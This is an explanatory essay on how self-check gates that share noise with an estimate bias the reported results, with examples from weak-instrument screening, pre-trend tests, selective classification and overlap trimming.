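A gate can change the average error of the estimates it admits. Suppose an estimator is unbiased over all samples. If the gate depends only on something unrelated to the error, such as a sample size fixed before collecting data, the admitted estimates are unbiased too. But if the gate uses the same data as the estimate, as many self-checks do, the same noise can affect both. The gate may then admit more samples whose errors lie in one direction.

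### A gate that shares noise with the estimate

Let G be the gate statistic and Z the estimate's error, measured in standard errors. Both are standard normal, with correlation ρ. If the gate admits samples in which G is below a cutoff c, the mean error among the admitted estimates is

−ρ · φ(c)/Φ(c),

where φ is the normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution, as before. With a correlation of 0.5 and the lower half admitted, c is 0 and the mean error is −0.5 × 0.80 = −0.40 standard errors. With a correlation of zero, it is zero at any cutoff. A stricter gate makes the bias worse. If it admits only the lowest tenth, the mean error is −0.88.

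Checking interval coverage may not reveal the bias. When the gate admits half the samples, 95% of the intervals still contain the true value, but 4.5% lie entirely below it and only 0.5% entirely above it, instead of 2.5% on each side. When the gate admits a tenth of them, coverage falls to 89%.

The correlation can be hard to foresee. Suppose engineers report the average of a set of readings only if the readings' variance is low. If the readings are normally distributed, the sample average and sample variance are independent, so this rule doesn't bias the reported averages. If they are exponentially distributed, most values are small and a few are large, and a large value raises both the average and the variance. In large samples, the correlation between the two approaches 0.71, and reporting only the half of the sets with the lowest variance makes the reported averages too low by about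 0.56 standard errors on average.

### Screening out weak instruments

Economists have studied this problem in detail because they often use such a gate with instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects without an experiment. For example, people with more schooling earn more, but they may also differ in other ways. American children born early in the year start school older, so compulsory attendance laws let them leave with slightly less schooling. Angrist and Kolesár (2021), in *One Instrument to Rule Them All*, revisit a 1991 study that used season of birth as the instrument. Among men born in the 1930s, those born in the first quarter of the year had 0.106 fewer years of schooling and earned about 1.1% less. Dividing 1.1% by 0.106 gives a return of roughly 10% per year of schooling, provided that season of birth affects wages only through schooling.

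The division is unstable if the instrument barely affects schooling, because the denominator is then close to zero. Economists divide the instrument's estimated effect on schooling by its standard error to get t, then square t to get the first-stage F, which measures the instrument's strength. Many trust the result only if F exceeds 10. In the schooling study, F was above 60.

This gate shares noise with the estimate. In any sample, the instrument has some chance correlation with hidden traits, such as ability, that affect both schooling and wages. That correlation can raise F while also pushing the estimate toward the result of an ordinary regression, whose bias the instrument was supposed to remove. In Angrist and Kolesár's model, the expected error in a sample with a given t is

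B · (t − t₀)/t,

where t₀ is the average of t over repeated samples and B is the bias of ordinary regression when the instrument is weak. If t₀ is 2, F averages 5, and a sample passes the gate only if t is above 3.16. Its expected error is then at least 37% of B. The model gives the following results for this instrument.

| Samples kept | Share of samples | Median bias, as a share of B |
|---|---|---|
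| All | 100% | At most 5.4% |
| Those in which t has the expected sign | 98% | At most 2.7% |
| Those in which F is above 10 | 12% | At least 37% |

Angrist and Kolesár prove that, when results are reported only if t exceeds a cutoff, the median bias is smallest with a cutoff of zero. Samples with the wrong sign are rare, but their expected errors are larger than B, so removing them reduces the bias. Economists can use this rule only if they know the sign in advance, as they do from the attendance laws.

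Screening also affects the error rate of statistical tests. *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) shows that a nominal 5% test with the F > 10 rule can reject a true hypothesis 11.3% of the time. This holds even if economists report an unbounded interval, which rejects nothing, whenever F is below 10. If they discard those samples instead, the error rate among the rest is higher. If half the samples pass, for example, 11.3% of all samples would be 22.6% of those reported.

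Lee and colleagues describe three ways to bring the error rate down to 5%. Economists can raise the threshold for F from 10 to 104.7, or keep it at 10 and extend intervals 3.43 standard errors in each direction instead of 1.96. The third method, called tF, varies this multiplier with F, from 4.92 when F is 6.25 to 2.16 when F is 49. In 57 papers from the *American Economic Review*, roughly half of the results that passed the conventional thresholds lost statistical significance under either of the first two rules, while just over a fifth lost it under tF. The published version, *Valid t-Ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2022), covers 61 papers and reports that the correction increases standard errors by at least 49% for a quarter of the results.

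Angrist and Kolesár consider such corrections mostly unnecessary because they protect against an extreme case. The conventional test exceeds its 5% error rate only if the hidden traits create a correlation above 0.565 between the errors in the schooling and wage equations, and it exceeds 10% only above about 0.76. In three well-known studies, the estimated correlation never exceeded 0.47. For such studies, tF would make intervals 42% longer at an F of 16 but improve coverage little. Three studies are limited evidence, and the uncertainty interval for the highest of these correlations extends to 0.64. Angrist and Kolesár also argue that the correlation is generally low because most causal effects in economics are modest.

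*A Practical Guide to Weak Instruments* disagrees, arguing that conventional tests can mislead even when F is in the thousands. The standard error tends to be too small in the samples where the estimate is closest to the ordinary regression estimate, so most false findings fall on one side. Angrist and Kolesár reply that intervals are usually judged by their overall coverage, which does not require errors to be balanced between the two sides. Which criterion is appropriate depends on how the estimate will be used. Someone who acts only on high estimates, for example, should care if nearly all the errors are overestimates.

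Both sides agree that the Anderson–Rubin interval has correct coverage however weak the instrument is. It becomes unbounded when F is below about 4, so abstention is built into it. *Robust Inference with Weak Instruments* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the National Bureau of Economic Research, recommends intervals of this kind because they make screening unnecessary. At an F of 16, they are 15% to 32% longer than conventional ones. Economists can't avoid the extra length by using them only for weak instruments. Lee and colleagues prove that no finite threshold for F guarantees a 5% error rate if economists switch to the conventional test above it.

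### Testing for earlier trends

Another common gate in economics is the check for parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies. To estimate how a new law affects employment, for example, an economist compares the change in employment in a state that passed it with the change in a state that did not. The comparison assumes that employment would have followed parallel trends in both states without the law. Economists often check whether the trends were parallel in earlier years, and trust the estimate if they find no significant difference.

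This gate can increase bias. Suppose the economist has one estimate from before the law and one from after it, both measured relative to the last year before the law. Noise in that baseline year shifts both estimates in the same direction, so if every year is equally noisy, their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The law has no effect, but a steady difference in trends moves the later estimate up by 1.96 standard errors and the earlier one down by the same amount. The test detects the trend half the time. It misses the trend when noise pushes the earlier estimate up toward zero, and in those samples the later estimate is also 0.40 standard errors higher on average. The bias in those samples is therefore 2.36 standard errors rather than 1.96, and the chance of falsely finding an effect is 67% rather than 50%.

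In *Pre-test with Caution*, Roth (2022) measured this distortion under realistic conditions. He found 70 papers in three economics journals that plotted such estimates over time, 12 of which had usable data and met his other criteria. For each of the 12, he calculated the bias that would result if the groups had a linear difference in trends that the usual test detects half the time. In ten of the 12 studies, the bias in the average effect was larger among results that passed the test than among all results, by as much as 48%. For the effect in the first period after the change, the bias was larger by as much as 103%.

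The error rates varied considerably between studies. In one, 49% of all the nominal 95% intervals missed the true average effect, compared with 75% of those that passed the test. In another, the share was 49% for all intervals and 28% for those that passed. When trends were truly parallel, at most 5% of the intervals missed, even with the gate. The usual test rejects large differences in either direction, so the shifts cancel when there is no trend. The gate therefore causes bias mainly when the assumption it checks is false. Roth notes that his sample contains only published studies, which may have unusually weak tests if journals prefer papers without significant earlier trends.

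The gate can still lower the average bias across a collection of studies by removing some of the biased ones. Suppose half of all studies have the trend from the small example, the rest have none, and the test wrongly rejects 5% of those without a trend. Without the gate, the average bias is 0.98 standard errors. With it, about 34% of the remaining studies are biased, by 2.36 standard errors on average, so the overall average falls to 0.81. But if 90% of studies have the trend, the gate raises the average bias from 1.76 to 1.95. Roth draws the same conclusion from a general formula. The gate is least useful when most studies are flawed or the test has little power.

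### How to avoid the bias, and at what cost

To avoid biasing the reported results, the gate statistic must be unrelated to the estimate's error. Fixing the cutoff in advance doesn't ensure this. Economists had settled on F > 10 long before most of the studies that use it, yet screening on it can still bias the results. Gates based on the design, such as the number of sensors and planned rounds, meet the condition without a statistical penalty, but they can't detect problems that appear only in the data.

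Engineers can instead use separate data for the gate and the estimate. If the two parts are independent, the estimate's error does not depend on whether the gate passed. Using half the data for each raises the estimate's standard error by 41%. It also weakens the gate, which in the example with two estimates would detect the trend only 28% of the time instead of 50%. The split must keep related cases together, for example by assigning each machine's readings to only one part.

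Sometimes a researcher can design the gate so that its noise doesn't affect the estimate. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) describes a test for pre-treatment trends that uses all the data and has this property if the observations' errors are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Selection-conditional inference keeps the original gate but bases the interval on how the estimate would vary among samples that pass it. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) takes this approach in its defense of testing for earlier trends. The resulting interval is often wider. Suppose someone reports an estimate only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. For an estimate of 4 standard errors, the usual 95% interval runs from 2.0 to 6.0, and the conditional one from about 1.7 to 6.0. For an estimate of 2, just above the cutoff, the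 usual interval runs from 0.04 to 3.96, and the conditional one from about −90 to 2.3. The lower limit is so low because even a very low true value would give an estimate just above the cutoff in the rare samples that pass.

Conformal intervals need a correction too, since a guarantee for 95% of all new cases may not hold for those that pass a gate. If the gate applies a fixed rule to each case separately, the engineers can calibrate using only past cases that pass it. This doesn't work if the gate admits, say, the ten most confident cases in a batch, because whether one passes depends on the others. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, solve this by swapping each admitted case with every calibration case. They keep the calibration cases that the gate would have admitted in its place and compute the interval from those.

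The resulting interval is valid for admitted cases if the new and old cases were exchangeable before selection, but it may rest on few cases. If only 1% of 1,000 calibration cases would have passed, ten remain, and the 95% interval is unbounded because it needs at least 19. The guarantee is an average over the admitted cases, so it does not ensure 95% coverage within each group of people or machines.

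### Who gets an answer

Even if every admitted estimate is accurate, the admitted cases may not represent the rest. In the test of the vibration alarm on 1,000 machines, the gate rejected 50% of the faulty machines and 37.5% of the healthy ones. The fault rate was 17% among the admitted machines and 25% among the rejected ones, so an average over the reported results would make the fleet look healthier than it is.

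Abstention can also widen existing gaps in accuracy between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) found that as classifiers abstained more on five image and text datasets, average accuracy usually rose, but the gaps often grew, and accuracy fell for some groups. This was most likely when a classifier relied on a clue, such as the background of a photograph, that pointed to the wrong answer for one group.

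To see why, suppose each prediction has a score whose size is the classifier's confidence and whose sign is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. The scores are normally distributed in each of two groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1.28 in group A and −0.25 in group B. The classifier reports only when its confidence is above 1.

| | Group A (90% of cases) | Group B (10% of cases) | Everyone |
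|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if it always reports | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Reporting rate with the cutoff | 62% | 33% | 59% |
| Accuracy among reported cases | 98% | 32% | 94% |

The cutoff removes the least confident predictions, those with scores near zero. In group B, more of the confident predictions are wrong than right, so removing the less confident ones lowers the group's accuracy. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad class of symmetric score distributions, including this one, abstaining raises a group's accuracy if it was originally above 50% and lowers it if it was below.

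Requiring equal reporting rates would not solve this. Lowering the cutoff for group B until the classifier reports on 62% of that group's cases gives an accuracy of only about 36% on them. The classifier is outside its validated range for group B, so it should report nothing for that group until someone improves it. Jones and colleagues trained classifiers to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention, and abstaining then raised accuracy in every group. Their training method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

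*Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm* (Yin, Ton and colleagues, 2023) instead adds abstention to an existing classifier. The method withholds cases so that no group's accuracy falls below its original level and differences between groups stay within a chosen limit. The paper also calculates how many abstentions these conditions require, because the people who handle the withheld cases have limited time. Whoever sets such a rule should measure the burden of abstention separately for each group. If one group's tests are inconclusive twice as often, its members face twice as many repeat visits and delays, even if the reported results are equally accurate for everyone.

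### When trimming changes the question

In studies of causal effects, researchers often leave part of the population out of the analysis. Suppose doctors almost never give a certain drug to patients with kidney disease. The data will contain too few treated patients with kidney disease to compare with untreated ones. A common method weights each treated patient by one divided by the probability that a similar patient would get the drug. If that probability is 1%, each such patient counts as 100, and the estimate can depend on a handful of people.

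*Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) proposes trimming such cases. It derives the cutoffs that minimize the variance of the estimate and suggests, as a simple approximation, keeping only patients whose probability of treatment is between 0.1 and 0.9, so that no weight can exceed 10. The rule depends on patients' characteristics and treatments but not on their outcomes, so it does not favor samples in which the drug happened to look good.

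However, the estimate now applies only to the patients who remain. Suppose they make up 70% of the population, and the drug lowers their risk of death by 10 percentage points. If it does nothing for the other 30%, the average reduction for everyone is 7 points. Without any assumption about the excluded patients, Manski-style bounds on that average range from a 23-point increase in risk to a 37-point reduction. The trimmed estimate may be unbiased and precise for the patients it covers, but a doctor can't use it to decide whether to give the drug to an excluded patient, such as someone with kidney disease.

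Trimming causes a further problem when the excluded group changes from one estimate to the next. *Dealing with positivity violations in mediation analysis via weighted controlled effects* (He and Zhang, 2026) studies booster vaccines in people who already have antibodies. He and Zhang want to estimate the risk of infection if a booster brought everyone's antibodies to a given level. A booster is unlikely to leave someone with fewer antibodies than before, so people who start high provide no evidence about low levels. For each level, they therefore include only people with more than a small probability of reaching it.

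In the illustration, starting levels are standard normal and the booster adds a random positive amount. With a cutoff near zero, the estimate for a post-booster level of 0 covers roughly the half of participants who started below 0, while the estimate for a post-booster level of 2 covers about 98% of participants. If the risk of infection depended only on the starting level, at 10% for the average person and 2 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation, the trimmed estimates would be 11.6% at level 0 and 10.1% at level 2. Higher antibodies after the booster would appear to protect people, although in this example they have no effect on risk.

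He and Zhang warn that comparing two such estimates is not a valid way to estimate a causal effect. They instead compare the two levels among people who could plausibly reach either one. In the example, both risks are then 11.6%. This correctly shows no effect, but it applies only to the half of participants who started with the fewest antibodies.
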